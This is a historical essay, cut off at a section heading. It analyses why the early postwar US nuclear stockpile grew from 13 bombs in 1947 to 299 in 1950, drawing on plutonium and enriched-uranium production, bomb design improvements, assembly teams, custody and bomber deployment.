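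Leaving the uranium in the waste was reasonable during the war, since the bismuth phosphate process worked and a better one would have taken time to develop. After the war it became a serious problem, because the country still depended on foreign ore. In 1947 the AEC ordered General Electric to develop a replacement called REDOX (reduction-oxidation), which used an organic solvent to extract both plutonium and uranium in a continuous flow. According to Gerber, the AEC insisted on speed because the old process was wasting scarce uranium. Even so, the REDOX plant did not open until January 1952. That same year Hanford converted an unused wartime separation building to recover uranium from the waste. Gerber writes that much of the American supply was then in the site's tanks.

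Neither plant came in time to help the stockpile before 1950. Until then, every kilogram of plutonium required about four metric tons of newly mined uranium. Running the reactors at reduced power saved uranium, since at the rate of early 1947 Hanford needed about 450 metric tons a year instead of nearly 1,000.

### New reactors

In the spring of 1947, a few months after taking over from the Army, the AEC directed General Electric to build two more reactors at Hanford, and it announced the expansion in August. According to Gerber, the expansion was the largest peacetime construction project in American history to that point. It cost about $350 million, compared with $230 million for the original Hanford works, though part of the increase came from the end of wartime price controls.

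H Reactor started in October 1949 and DR in October 1950. DR stood for "D replacement." The AEC put it next to D so that it could take over if D's graphite failed. In 1947, the AEC still took the swelling seriously enough to spend money on a reactor that might add nothing to total output.

The expansion at Hanford also included forty-two more waste tanks and a plant that turned plutonium into metal, so Los Alamos no longer had to do that step.

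*Plutonium Acquisitions* lists H at 400 megawatts and DR at 250. The reactor formula gives an upper limit for each stage of the build-up, assuming that every reactor ran at its design power all year:

| Reactors | Design power (megawatts) | Most plutonium per year (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| D and F | 500 | 164 |
| B, D and F | 750 | 246 |
| B, D, F and H | 1,150 | 378 |
| B, D, F, H and DR | 1,400 | 460 |

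H was a substantial addition, but it came late. If its plutonium took as long to come through as F's had in 1945, H would not have had its full effect on Hanford's output until about June 1950, when the official count reached 299 bombs. DR started after that, and the next reactor, C, did not run until November 1952. Nearly all the plutonium in those 299 bombs therefore came from the three reactors the Army had finished by February 1945.

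### Enriched uranium

Oak Ridge's output rose while Hanford's fell. Los Alamos received less than a kilogram of enriched uranium a day in the month before Hiroshima, 1.9 kilograms a day by December 1945, and an average of 2.3 kilograms a day over 1946. The share of uranium-235 also rose, from about 82 percent in July 1945 to 95 percent at the end of 1946, according to Wellerstein, who took these figures from a legible graph in another volume of the Army's history. By the end of 1946, Los Alamos had received about 1,100 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for 17 bombs of the Hiroshima type.

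The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001) gives production by fiscal year. The figures below are kilograms of uranium-235, not total uranium. The last column includes only uranium enriched to 90 percent or more, the grade best suited to bombs.

| Fiscal year | Uranium-235 produced (kg) | At 90 percent or more (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 391 | 0 |
| 1946 | 1,538 | 571 |
| 1947 | 1,673 | 1,637 |
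| 1948 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| 1949 | 1,552 | 1,473 |
| 1950 | 1,737 | 1,570 |
| 1951 | 1,016 | 1,016 |
| 1952 | 3,923 | 3,877 |
| 1953 | 6,766 | 6,765 |

The department counted the Y-12 plant's 1945 output under 1946, so the 1945 row shows no bomb-grade uranium even though the Hiroshima bomb used some 50 kilograms of uranium-235. The first two rows also count some material twice. K-25's product in those years was only 26 to 29 percent uranium-235, and Y-12 enriched some of it further, so the same uranium could appear in both plants' totals.

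The production figures are cleaner from 1947 on, and they are nearly flat. Oak Ridge produced only 4 percent more uranium-235 in fiscal 1950 than in fiscal 1947, while the stockpile grew to 23 times its earlier size. In fiscal 1951 production fell to its lowest level since 1945, but the stockpile still grew by 139 bombs.

The closure of Y-12 caused the dip in 1948. Its magnetic separators, called calutrons, lost very little uranium-235 and reached high enrichment in a single step. But much of the uranium ended up on the inner walls of the machines, and crews had to scrape it off, purify it chemically and feed it in again. *Highly Enriched Uranium* says that the process used "an inordinate amount of manpower". Meanwhile, the gaseous diffusion plant had improved. Its second building, K-27, came into full operation in February 1946, and in fiscal 1947 the two buildings together produced uranium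 enriched to above 90 percent without Y-12.

Once diffusion could do all the enrichment more cheaply, the government stopped making enriched uranium in the calutrons. This saved labour and money but reduced output. Y-12 had produced 456 kilograms of uranium-235 in fiscal 1947, more than a quarter of the total. The diffusion plant's production rose by only 78 kilograms the next year, so total output fell by 377 kilograms.

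By 1950 the existing buildings had made up the loss. The AEC did not approve a new building, K-29, until March 1949, and it approved two more, K-31 and K-33, after the Korean War began in June 1950. Construction of a second diffusion complex, at Paducah, Kentucky, began in 1951. It started production in 1952 but enriched uranium to only about 2 percent U-235, as feed for the other plants. Construction of a third complex, at Portsmouth, Ohio, began in 1952, and production started there in September 1954.

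With the new plants, the country produced 22,809 kilograms of uranium-235 in fiscal 1955, thirteen times as much as in 1950. But the plants were approved too late to affect the 1950 stockpile. Even K-29, the earliest addition, was approved only fifteen months before the count of 299.

### Material and bombs compared

By 1947, Oak Ridge was making nearly 140 kilograms of uranium-235 a month and Hanford about 9 kilograms of plutonium. A gun-type bomb used about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, so Oak Ridge could have supplied enough for between two and three of them a month, while Hanford could have supplied enough plutonium for one and a half Nagasaki cores. Wellerstein notes that the Army and the AEC wanted cores that combined the two materials because they worried about the scarcity of plutonium and had uranium to spare.

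Plutonium was scarce, but the supply did not limit the stockpile to 13 bombs. By the end of August 1946, Hanford had separated 227 kilograms. The first four plutonium explosions had used about 25, leaving enough for some 32 Nagasaki cores, but the Army had nine. By April 1947 the remainder had grown to about 277 kilograms, enough for 44 cores, yet the official stockpile count in June was 13. A 10 percent error in Wellerstein's reading would not explain the difference.

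Less than a third of the available plutonium was in finished weapons in 1947, so Hanford's troubles cannot explain the size of the stockpile that year. Some of the rest must have been in transit, in scrap or in experiments, and some may have been held for a better design, since Los Alamos was already working on cores that needed less plutonium.

By 1950 the position had reversed. The stockpile held 299 bombs, but Hanford had separated enough plutonium for at most about 190 cores like the one in the Nagasaki bomb. This limit assumes that all three old reactors ran at full design power without a break after April 1947, and that H did the same from October 1949. Hanford's total output from 1945 to the end of June 1950 would then have been at most about 1,180 kilograms. The true figure must be lower because B was shut until 1948. At least about a hundred bombs therefore could not have had Nagasaki-type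 cores, and the extra bombs had to come from replacing plutonium with uranium or using less plutonium in each core.

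## How many bombs a given amount of material could make

The stockpile of 1950 was larger than the supply of plutonium seems to allow because the United States had changed what it put into each bomb. If the other parts are available, the number of bombs a country can add depends on two quantities:

new bombs = fissile material available ÷ fissile material per bomb

Reactors and enrichment plants increase the supply of fissile material, and weapon designers can reduce the amount each bomb needs. Halving the material per bomb doubles the number of bombs, just as doubling output would. A design that needs less material also yields more bombs from material already in store, including the cores of older bombs.

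A designer can use an improvement either to save material or to get a larger explosion from the same amount. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, raised this choice with the AEC's advisers in April 1947. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he asked what rules should relate a bomb's efficiency, the amount of material in it, the size of its explosion and the supply of material.

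### The unused uranium of 1947

Oak Ridge produced 1,746 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent or more in fiscal 1947, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium*. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of less enriched uranium, so by weight this was enough for 27 gun-type bombs. Including the 603 kilograms of the same grade made before July 1946, Oak Ridge had produced enough for about 37. The stockpile grew by four bombs that year, which Norris and colleagues identify as Mark 3 implosion bombs, so apparently none of the year's uranium went into a gun-type bomb.

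The Hiroshima bomb yielded the equivalent of about 230 tons of TNT per kilogram of enriched uranium, while the Nagasaki bomb yielded about 3,400 tons per kilogram of plutonium. Part of the difference arises because plutonium fissions more readily, but most of it comes from the Nagasaki bomb's use of implosion.

The General Advisory Committee discussed the problem at the end of March 1947. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the committee was concerned that the only wartime use of uranium-235 had been in the "extremely inefficient gun-type model". Oak Ridge was running well and Hanford badly, so the committee thought it urgent to find a way to use uranium in an implosion bomb. A few days later, the AEC's report to Truman listed the need for such a weapon among serious weaknesses.

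Groves had planned a uranium implosion bomb for September 1945, before the AEC existed. Wellerstein estimates that the Army would have had enough uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb by mid-September, and that a programme limited to gun-type bombs could have delivered one about every two months.

The waste of material only partly explains why the AEC left the uranium idle in 1947. A gun-type bomb uses up its uranium only when it explodes, so the AEC could have built 30 of them as a stopgap and later recovered the metal for a better design. But building them would have taken staff and parts that Los Alamos needed for other work, and the laboratory expected to replace the design. Bradbury also pointed out that the gun-type bomb was still untested.

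### Composite and levitated cores

Los Alamos had two main ways to get more from its material. A composite core combined plutonium with some of the surplus uranium, so each bomb needed less plutonium. A levitated core used a different internal arrangement to make the implosion more efficient. Norris and colleagues write that levitation raised the yield by 75 percent from the same amount of fissile material.

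Both ideas dated from the war. Los Alamos had run calculations on levitation by March 1945, and in July Oppenheimer and Groves were considering a composite core. *Operation SANDSTONE*, a short history of the 1948 tests, explains that the wartime laboratory set aside more efficient designs because the Hiroshima and Nagasaki models were simpler. The laboratory proposed a levitated core for the Bikini tests of 1946, but the planners chose the existing Nagasaki type.

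Composite cores reached the stockpile first. Norris and colleagues date their arrival to the end of 1947, for use in the Mark 3. In January 1948 the country held 50 cores, 41 of them composite. The other nine were plutonium alone, the same number that the Army had held in August 1946. Nearly all the growth since then had therefore come from composite cores, which nobody had yet exploded.

Even with composite cores, the arsenal depended on Hanford, because each core still needed some plutonium. Wellerstein compared a range of possible mixtures with the output of 1945 and 1946 and found that plutonium limited the number of bombs in nearly all of them, because uranium was so plentiful. To build bombs without relying on the reactors, Los Alamos needed an implosion core made of uranium alone, and that became its next priority.

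### The Sandstone tests

Bradbury gave the advisers a list of nine schemes for improving implosion or saving uranium-235. He also wanted to test the bombs already in production, because Los Alamos had made many small changes to them since the war that together might have made them less reliable. The advisers recommended holding a scientific test in the spring of 1948, and Truman approved the preliminary plan on 27 June 1947.

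The tests, called Operation Sandstone, took place at Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Unlike the Bikini tests, they measured how well new cores worked. The task force set off each device on a 200-foot steel tower surrounded by instruments. Pilotless B-17 bombers carried filters through the cloud to collect radioactive debris, from which chemists could work out how much of the core had fissioned. Some of the most useful fission products decayed quickly, so the Air Force flew the samples in relays to Los Alamos in less than thirty hours.

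| Shot | Local date | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| X-Ray | 15 April 1948 | 37 |
| Yoke | 1 May 1948 | 49 |
| Zebra | 15 May 1948 | 18 |

The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 21 kilotons, so X-Ray and Yoke were much more powerful and Zebra slightly less. Yoke produced the largest explosion of the three, but the designers considered it an inefficient use of fissile material. A smaller explosion from much less material could be more useful to a country short of bombs.

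Testing also used up cores when the country had only about 50. Los Alamos shipped six to the Pacific, and the AEC allowed it to explode three. On 1 April 1948, two weeks before X-Ray, Soviet restrictions on trains to Berlin raised fears of war, and the AEC and its military partners briefly discussed postponing the series to preserve the stockpile. Hewlett and Duncan write that General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic weapons organisation, wanted to go ahead with the first shot but thought the other two might have to be cancelled if the crisis worsened.

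The results changed production almost at once. In May, before Zebra had been fired, Bradbury ordered the laboratory to stop making the old standard cores so that all fissile material would go into the new models. Making Mark 4 components took priority even over completing bombs already in production. By January 1949, with the conversion under way, the AEC expected to make more bombs than the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for in their late-1947 schedule.

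*Operation SANDSTONE* says the tests led "directly" to more bombs and more powerful ones. That is fair for 1949 and 1950, but the growth from 13 bombs to 50 came too early to be a result of the tests. The fiscal year ended only six weeks after Zebra, and the 50 cores already existed in January. The tests still mattered for the early bombs because they gave the first evidence from a full explosion that composite cores worked.

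### Where 286 more bombs came from

The stockpile grew by 286 bombs between June 1947 and June 1950. To help determine how much of this growth required better cores, the table shows how many bombs of the 1945 designs the same material would have made. It divides each year's plutonium by the 6.2 kilograms in a Nagasaki core and each year's bomb-grade uranium by the 64 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb.

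| Fiscal year | Bombs added | Nagasaki cores from that year's plutonium | Hiroshima bombs from that year's uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 37 | 18 to 26 | 22 |
| 1949 | 120 | 27 to 40 | 25 |
| 1950 | 129 | 27 to 56 | 26 |
| Total | 286 | 72 to 122 | 73 |

The uranium figures come from recorded output, but the plutonium figures are estimates based on reactor power. The upper estimates assume that every available reactor ran at its full design power, with B back in service from the summer of 1948 and H running from October 1949. The lower estimates assume that the three old reactors stayed at the reduced power of early 1947 and that H's plutonium came too late to count.

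If Hanford kept producing plutonium at its recent rate through May and June 1947, the plutonium not in the 13 bombs at the end of June would have been enough for about 35 more Nagasaki-type cores. The unused uranium would have been enough for about 37 Hiroshima-type bombs. A 10 percent error in Wellerstein's plutonium total would change the estimate of 35 cores by about five.

The stockpile grew by 37 bombs in fiscal 1948. This was possible without any improvement in design, because the leftover plutonium and the year's new output were together enough for at least 53 Nagasaki cores. In fiscal 1949 the stockpile grew by 120 bombs, but the new plutonium was enough for at most 40 Nagasaki cores.

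The share of the total growth credited to better cores depends on what would have happened to the uranium without them. The next table covers two cases. In the first, the uranium stays in storage, as most of it apparently did in 1947. In the second, the AEC puts all of it into gun-type bombs.

| Source of the 286 bombs | Uranium stays in storage | Uranium goes into gun-type bombs |
|---|---|---|
| New material | 72 to 122 | 145 to 195 |
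| Material left over in June 1947 | 35 | 72 |
| Better cores | 129 to 179 | 19 to 69 |

If the uranium stays in storage, better cores account for 45 to 63 percent of the growth, new plutonium for 25 to 43 percent and leftover plutonium for about 12 percent. This calculation is closer to what the AEC did, because the AEC had no gun-type cores in January 1948 and its advisers wanted to use the uranium in implosion bombs. It attributes every bomb that uranium made possible to better design, even though Oak Ridge had to produce the uranium.

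If the uranium had gone into gun-type bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima, the country could have come close to 299 bombs with the designs of 1945. But about 110 of them would have been gun-type, and the whole arsenal would have had a yield of only about 4 to 5 megatons, compared with the official figure of 9.53 megatons for 1950. Even on this assumption, better design roughly doubled the explosive force that the country got from its material.

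Both versions of the calculation assume that all the material went into bombs. Some of it must have been in scrap, in transit or in reserve in 1950, as it had been in 1947. The bombs therefore contained less material than the calculation assumes, and better cores account for a larger share of the growth. The split between new material and better cores also depends partly on the method of counting. Better cores allowed more bombs to be made from both old and new material, but the calculation credits new material only with the bombs it would have made at the old rate.

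A reasonable estimate is that better cores accounted for about half of the stockpile's growth, including the growth from using uranium that would otherwise have stayed in storage. The calculation cannot separate the contributions of composite cores, levitation and all-uranium cores.

### More bombs without new factories

Almost none of this growth came from new plants. Oak Ridge's output was flat, and nearly all the plutonium came from the three wartime reactors.

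Improving bomb design was also cheaper and quicker than building more production capacity. The Sandstone tests cost about $20 million, compared with about $350 million for the postwar expansion at Hanford. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of research, because the tests depended on Los Alamos, which the country was already paying for. The laboratory was also wearing out, and by the summer of 1948 it was planning new buildings that would cost $107 million over five years, although the AEC approved only those needed immediately.

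A new reactor adds plutonium gradually, and only after it starts. A core design that needs less material can yield more bombs from existing plutonium and uranium as well as from new production. The 135 bombs retired in fiscal 1950 gave the AEC a large supply of old cores to rework. If a new design needed a third less material, two old bombs would supply enough for three new ones.

Better bomb designs also changed which plants were worth expanding. Before Sandstone, the AEC concentrated on Hanford because it had no efficient bomb that used only uranium. Afterwards, it could use additional enriched uranium to make efficient bombs. In March 1949, ten months after Zebra, the AEC approved K-29, a new enrichment building at Oak Ridge. Its engineers expected improved barriers and compressors to extract more uranium-235 from each ton of raw material, at a lower cost per kilogram, than the wartime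 buildings did.

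## Assembling bombs and delivering them

By April 1947 the United States had separated enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. But on 3 April, three months after the AEC took over the programme, President Truman learned that the armed forces could not load a working bomb onto an aircraft that day or the next.

### The meeting of 3 April 1947

David Lilienthal took the other commissioners to the White House with a short report on what they had found. Truman began to read it at Lilienthal's suggestion. The first of the "serious weaknesses" it listed was that the supply of atomic bombs was very small. The next sentence had a blank for the number of bombs for which the AEC had all the necessary parts. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Lilienthal said the number aloud when Truman reached the blank, and the president looked shocked.

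Truman then read that none of these bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that had always done that work had broken up, and the Army had not finished training soldiers to replace them. Later pages described shortages of ore and certain bomb parts, the precarious state of the Hanford reactors and the wasteful method of separating plutonium.

Truman asked what the AEC proposed to do. Lilienthal had just begun to answer when Charles Ross, a White House secretary, came in with news that the Senate had defeated a motion to send the commissioners' nominations back to committee. Lilienthal, whose fitness for the job had been bitterly debated for a month, lost track of what he was saying, and they did not discuss remedies until almost two weeks later.

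On 16 April Lilienthal returned with the secretaries of war and the navy and Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff. Truman read a second memorandum, which recommended how much fissile material to produce that year and how much to spare for uses other than bombs. It too left the numbers blank, and Lilienthal again supplied them aloud. Truman wrote his approval in the margin and asked Lilienthal to add the numbers in ink and keep the paper himself, because it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

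Robert Bacher, the only scientist among the commissioners, remembered the first briefing differently. In a 1981 Caltech interview, *Robert F. Bacher*, he said that Lilienthal had some of the story wrong, and that he himself had read the report to Truman and put in the numbers from memory. This is possible, since Bacher had recited the same numbers to the AEC's advisers in February, but he was speaking 34 years later and may have merged two meetings. In both versions, the AEC would not write the number of bombs on paper, even for the president.

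### Bacher's inspection

Bacher knew the numbers because he had inventoried the stock himself. The commissioners sent him to Los Alamos at the end of December 1946, just before the AEC took over. He spent two days in the laboratory's vault with Bradbury, a few physicists he trusted from the war, and the Army colonel in charge of the site.

The Army had a card for each container. Bacher chose containers, and the staff brought them down and opened them so that he could compare the contents with the cards. He tested uranium with a particle counter, since highly enriched uranium is more radioactive than ordinary uranium. He identified plutonium by handling it, because a large piece is unusually heavy and gives off enough heat to become too hot to hold, and he knew of nothing else that did so. A metal coating protected him from its radiation. The group checked a significant fraction of the metal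 but only sampled the material in solution, and everyone signed the result at the end. Bacher doubted that the Army had ever made such a physical check.

The inspection was good evidence that the plutonium and uranium listed on the cards existed. It could not show how many bombs would work, because that also depended on explosives, electrical parts and initiators. This is one reason historians give different figures for the stockpile of early 1947.

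The official total of 13 is for 30 June, almost three months after the meeting. The stockpile was probably still about nine when Bacher made his inventory. The number Lilienthal said aloud was probably seven, an estimate that goes back to David Rosenberg's 1982 article. Lilienthal later recalled that when he first went to Los Alamos, only one bomb had a good chance of working.

These figures can all be right. The AEC was referring to bombs with all their necessary parts, so it would not have counted a core without a good initiator. Even a complete set of parts might have failed. Seven is the best estimate of the number Truman heard.

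### Why a bomb in parts was not a weapon

The Army could not solve the problem by assembling its few bombs in advance, because an assembled Mark 3 began to deteriorate within days. Abrahamson, a historian and former Army officer who has written about the soldiers trained to assemble these bombs, explains why.

The batteries, similar to those in prewar cars, took 24 hours to charge and held their charge for three days. The crew then had to take off the bomb's outer case to recharge them, and could do this only once before the batteries needed replacing. An assembled Mark 3 therefore stayed ready for about three days, or perhaps a week with one round of servicing.

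A bomb could stay assembled with its core inside for only hours, because heat from the decaying plutonium soon began to soften the innermost explosive. Crews therefore inserted the core, through an opening in the side of the explosive sphere, just before they fitted the outer case and loaded the aircraft. If the mission was delayed, they had to take the core out again and let the explosive cool.

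The assembly team also had to test many parts before installing them. The bomb carried four small radar sets to measure its height above the ground, originally designed to warn fighter pilots of aircraft behind them. The team had to adjust each set and then take it up in a small plane to check that it switched on at the right altitude. The work required a building with steady power, a controlled climate and, because a spark could set off the explosives, protection against static electricity.

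Accounts of how long assembly took range from a week to a few hours. Richard Bice, a scientist at Sandia, said a team of experts needed a week. Rosenberg writes that 39 men worked for more than two days on each bomb. Abrahamson writes that soldiers cut the time from days to hours, but they did so by testing parts in advance and storing some of the larger sections already built. Rosenberg's figure is the safest estimate for assembling a Mark 3 from its parts, and the shorter times apply to a team that had warning and had prepared.

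### Initiators and explosives

Like the cores, the initiators and explosive castings were in short supply in 1947. General James McCormack, head of the AEC's weapons division, named these two parts as the most critical items when he reviewed production on 12 April.

The initiator depended on polonium-210, which has a half-life of 138 days. The share left after *t* days is

share left = 0.5^(*t* ÷ 138)

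which comes to 40 percent after six months and 16 percent after a year. Crews had to take the cores apart from time to time to find out whether the initiators inside could still supply enough neutrons.

A growing stockpile therefore needed more replacement initiators. If the AEC had replaced each initiator after one half-life, or 138 days, every bomb would have used about 2.6 a year. At that rate, the 13 bombs of 1947 would have needed about 34 initiators a year, the 50 bombs of 1948 about 130 and the 299 bombs of 1950 about 790. The real schedule may have been different, but the need would still have risen in proportion to the number of bombs.

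In early 1947 the chemical company Monsanto was making initiators in temporary buildings at Dayton, Ohio, and Los Alamos did some of the steps. Monsanto was also building a permanent plant at nearby Miamisburg. The design put the whole plant underground, and its complexity was delaying deliveries of material. McCormack doubted that the plant had to be so elaborate, but by then a new design would have taken even longer. At the end of March the AEC approved double shifts for the builders. It also added a shift at Dayton and had Los Alamos make initiators as an emergency measure, although this took people away from research. Monsanto moved the work to Miamisburg in 1948 and 1949.

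The explosives came from a Navy test station at Inyokern, California, which was not designed as a factory. It produced acceptable castings only after months of failure. Groves had approved more buildings there in October 1946, but six months later construction had not started, and McCormack expected no extra output before April 1948.

The first new castings from Inyokern reached Sandia in time for a successful assembly on 25 April 1947, the same month the first production Mark 3 entered the stockpile. These two parts probably account for much of the stockpile's slow growth until then, when Los Alamos had far more plutonium than it had put into bombs.

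### Soldiers replace scientists

In August 1946 Bradbury told Groves that the country's greatest atomic weakness was the lack of an organisation that could assemble a bomb at short notice. He wrote that in an emergency Los Alamos could make the parts faster than anyone could gather and train a crew.

Groves had already begun to form one at Sandia Base. On 19 August Colonel Gilbert Dorland, a 33-year-old Army engineer, activated a special battalion there with about sixty young officers who had engineering degrees but no knowledge of atomic energy. Many Los Alamos scientists doubted that soldiers could do the work. Dorland divided the work among three groups. One learned to handle the core, another the electrical system, and the third the explosives and casing, so nobody had to master the whole bomb and the groups could work at the same time.

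The AEC and the Army disagreed about how soon this battalion was ready. On 30 April 1947 Groves told the AEC that the battalion had been able to assemble the explosive charges since 15 December 1946. The report to Truman four weeks earlier had described its training as incomplete. Abrahamson's account supports both claims, since the soldiers assembled a practice bomb and loaded it on a B-29 before the end of 1946 but did not try this away from Sandia until November 1947.

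Conditions at Sandia were poor. When Oppenheimer and other AEC advisers visited in April 1947, they found technicians sorting parts left over from the war in a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings from an old air depot and a few newer ones. The staff impressed them, but almost everything else dismayed them. Later that year, a visiting general, Alfred Gruenther, asked "When are you going to show us the real thing?" after looking at a Mark 3.

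The first full trial, Operation Ajax, ran from 15 to 25 November 1947. Dorland's team took the parts of six bombs from storage, partly assembled them and loaded them onto aircraft with a portable building. They then flew a long, roundabout route to an airfield in Utah to simulate the journey to an overseas base. There they finished the bombs and handed them to the 509th Bombardment Group, the successor to the unit that had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its B-29s flew practice missions with all six and dropped one, without a core, over Inyokern, where its explosives went off at the right height.

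Ajax showed that soldiers could deliver several bombs from a remote airfield in about ten days, and that many stored parts needed repair before use. Three of Dorland's officers then joined the AEC's staff at Sandia to set inspection standards.

Few new teams followed until the Sandstone tests ended, because some of Dorland's men spent the spring of 1948 in the Pacific assembling the three test bombs. After that the number rose quickly. A Navy team assembled a bomb aboard an aircraft carrier in November, and the Air Force's first two teams qualified at about the same time. By January 1949 Dorland had seven fully qualified teams and was preparing fourteen more for mid-1950.

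### The Mark 4 and the move to factories

In Manhattan Project Voices' *Norris Bradbury's Interview Part 2*, Bradbury later called the early bombs, which included the Mark 3, "awful damn primitive". He said everything about them was wrong and storing them was incredibly difficult, but agreed with his interviewer that things were improving by about 1949.

The main improvement was the Mark 4, which entered the stockpile on 19 March 1949. Its size, shape and explosive system were much like those of the Mark 3, but the engineers at Sandia changed how people built and handled it. They grouped the electrical parts into units that a crew could fit in the field, and gave the airmen a way to check the batteries and circuits during flight. A later version let the crew insert the core after take-off, so a crash at the airfield could not cause a nuclear explosion.

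The design nearly reached the Air Force with an error in its electrical system that would have stopped the bomb from exploding. One of Dorland's officers, on loan to the AEC, found the error in the winter of 1948. If he had missed it, the growing stockpile count would have included bombs that did not work.

The AEC could build the Mark 4 on an assembly line because it was moving production out of the laboratory. In mid-1947 Los Alamos still did most of the manufacturing. An Army arsenal in Illinois supplied some mechanical parts, and private industry helped very little. The AEC later shifted the explosives work to an old ordnance plant at Burlington, Iowa, and in November 1949 a subsidiary of the manufacturer Western Electric took over Sandia.

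A privately compiled list, *U.S. Deployed Nuclear/Thermonuclear Weapons* (2024), appears to give total production as 120 Mark 3s and 550 Mark 4s. The government's own table records 179 bombs built by 30 June 1949. If only 120 of these were Mark 3s, the other 59 were probably Mark 4s from their first fifteen weeks of production, or about four a week. The country built 264 bombs in the following year, about five a week, so the two sources are consistent.

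Although the Mark 4 was produced in factories, it could not be kept ready for use indefinitely. It still needed a great deal of preparation, and its initiators decayed as fast as before.

### Who held the bombs

Even a trained team with a good bomb could not use it without a core, and the cores belonged to the AEC. The armed forces had objected to this from the start, and they pressed their case harder in early 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia.

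The AEC's first objections were technical, mainly that the military had too little training and too few facilities. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the dispute came to a head on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when James Forrestal, by then secretary of defense, asked Truman for the whole stockpile. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that men who might have to use the bomb needed to handle it regularly. He added that if the military held the bombs, it could spread them among several sites and help improve their design.

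Lilienthal answered that only the AEC had the expertise to keep the bombs safely, but he put more weight on the principle of civilian control. That was probably wise, because the argument about expertise had become much weaker. Soldiers had assembled six bombs in Utah and three in the Pacific, and the AEC had been in charge of the storage site where so many parts turned out to need repair.

Truman told the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that the AEC would keep custody. In September he tacitly approved a policy paper, NSC-30, under which the armed forces would plan for atomic war but only the president could decide to use the bomb.

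Custody therefore added steps to any attack. The president had to order the release of the cores, and the AEC had to hand them over to the teams holding the other parts. These steps probably took less time than assembly, since the soldiers could charge batteries and build up the explosive sphere while they waited. The arrangement lasted beyond the period covered by the stockpile figures. In July 1950 the Air Force began to station Mark 4 bombs without cores in Britain. Truman first let cores go to an overseas base, on Guam, in April 1951.

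### Aircraft, crews and bases

Only a modified bomber could carry the bomb, and according to an article from the Y-12 plant, each drop damaged the aircraft. From 1946 until 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty suitable B-29s, according to Rosenberg, all in the 509th at Roswell, New Mexico. The number of these bombers barely changed while the stockpile grew from 9 bombs to 50.

Before 1949, thirty aircraft were enough to carry the few bombs that the assembly teams could have prepared. Aircraft would have become the tightest limit if the teams had expanded and the fleet had not, but the Air Force modified more B-29s and added two newer bombers, the B-50 and the long-range B-36. By the middle of 1950, it had more than 200 aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb.

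Trained crews were harder to produce. Each needed a weaponeer, an airman who armed the bomb and monitored it on the way to the target. In the first exercises the Air Force borrowed Dorland's engineers as weaponeers, and they later trained its own men. Ordinary flying skills were also weak. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, ordered a mock night attack on Dayton from high altitude. He later wrote that no aircraft completed the mission as planned. In a war, those crews would have had to find Soviet cities using poorer maps while facing real defences.

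When the war ended, the Navy had no aircraft that could carry the atomic bomb. It had to convert three carriers to store and assemble the weapon, and its assembly team was ready before its bombers were.

A B-29 could not fly from the continental United States to targets deep in the Soviet Union and return, so the Air Force needed bases abroad. In July 1946 the commanders of the American and British air forces agreed informally to equip several British airfields for atomic bombs. According to Abrahamson, they consulted neither the president nor the prime minister. Groves sent two officers, one of whom stayed in civilian clothes to supervise the construction. In October the columnist Drew Pearson wrongly wrote that the United States had sent atomic bombs to Britain. The British air chief stopped the construction because he feared what would happen if reporters discovered it.

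Work resumed in the summer of 1948, when American B-29s went to Britain during the Berlin crisis. Another of Dorland's officers arranged two months of construction, which began in October, and the chosen airfields had simple assembly buildings before the end of the year. Truman had told Forrestal only in mid-September to sound out the British about such facilities, apparently unaware that work was already under way.

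At about the same time, Truman's advisers told him that storing bombs in Britain would save ten days in an emergency. An attack using bombs from New Mexico must therefore have taken more than ten days from the order in 1948.

| Year | Assembly teams | Suitable bombers | Overseas assembly sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | New Army battalion in training | About 30 | Work in Britain starts, then stops in October |
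| 1947 | One Army team, proven in November | About 30 | None ready; team carries its own building |
| 1948 | New Army, Navy and Air Force teams from midyear | About 30 for most of the year | British sites ready by December |
| 1949 | Seven in January | Rising | British sites |
| 1950 | Up to 21 by midyear, if training kept to plan | More than 200 | British sites; first bombs without cores arrive in July |

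### Bombs that could be used within ten days

Operation Ajax provides a way to estimate how much of the stockpile the United States could have used quickly. One team took six bombs from storage to practice missions in about ten days. This is slightly faster than Rosenberg's figure of more than two days per bomb, which would allow at most five in that time, but the team had done some of the work in advance.

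The estimates in the table multiply six bombs by the number of teams. The June 1947 figure is an upper limit, because the team did not prove itself until five months later. In June 1948 there were probably one or two teams. For June 1950, the lower estimate counts only the seven teams of January 1949, and the upper one assumes that all fourteen new teams qualified on time. By then the Mark 4, which was easier to assemble, may have allowed a faster pace.

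In each year there were enough aircraft for the number shown. The ten days run from the AEC's release of the cores to the bombers' takeoff, and don't include the time the president needed to decide. The estimates do not subtract bombers that would have been shot down or missed their targets. The estimates for 1947 and 1948 are probably too high, since storage in Britain was expected to save ten days.

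| End of June | Bombs counted | Assembly teams | Bombs ready for take-off within ten days | Share of stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 1 | At most 6 | At most 46 percent |
| 1948 | 50 | 1 to 2 | 6 to 12 | 12 to 24 percent |
| 1950 | 299 | 7 to 21 | 42 to 126 | 14 to 42 percent |

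## Whether the slow growth was forced or chosen

The United States had only 13 bombs in June 1947. It may have been unable to build many more by then, or it may have stopped trying very hard once the war was over. Any general lesson from the case depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. Here a limit counts as forced if no amount of money, staff or attention could have removed it in time, and as chosen if the government could have removed it but did not, whether by decision or neglect.

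### Demobilisation

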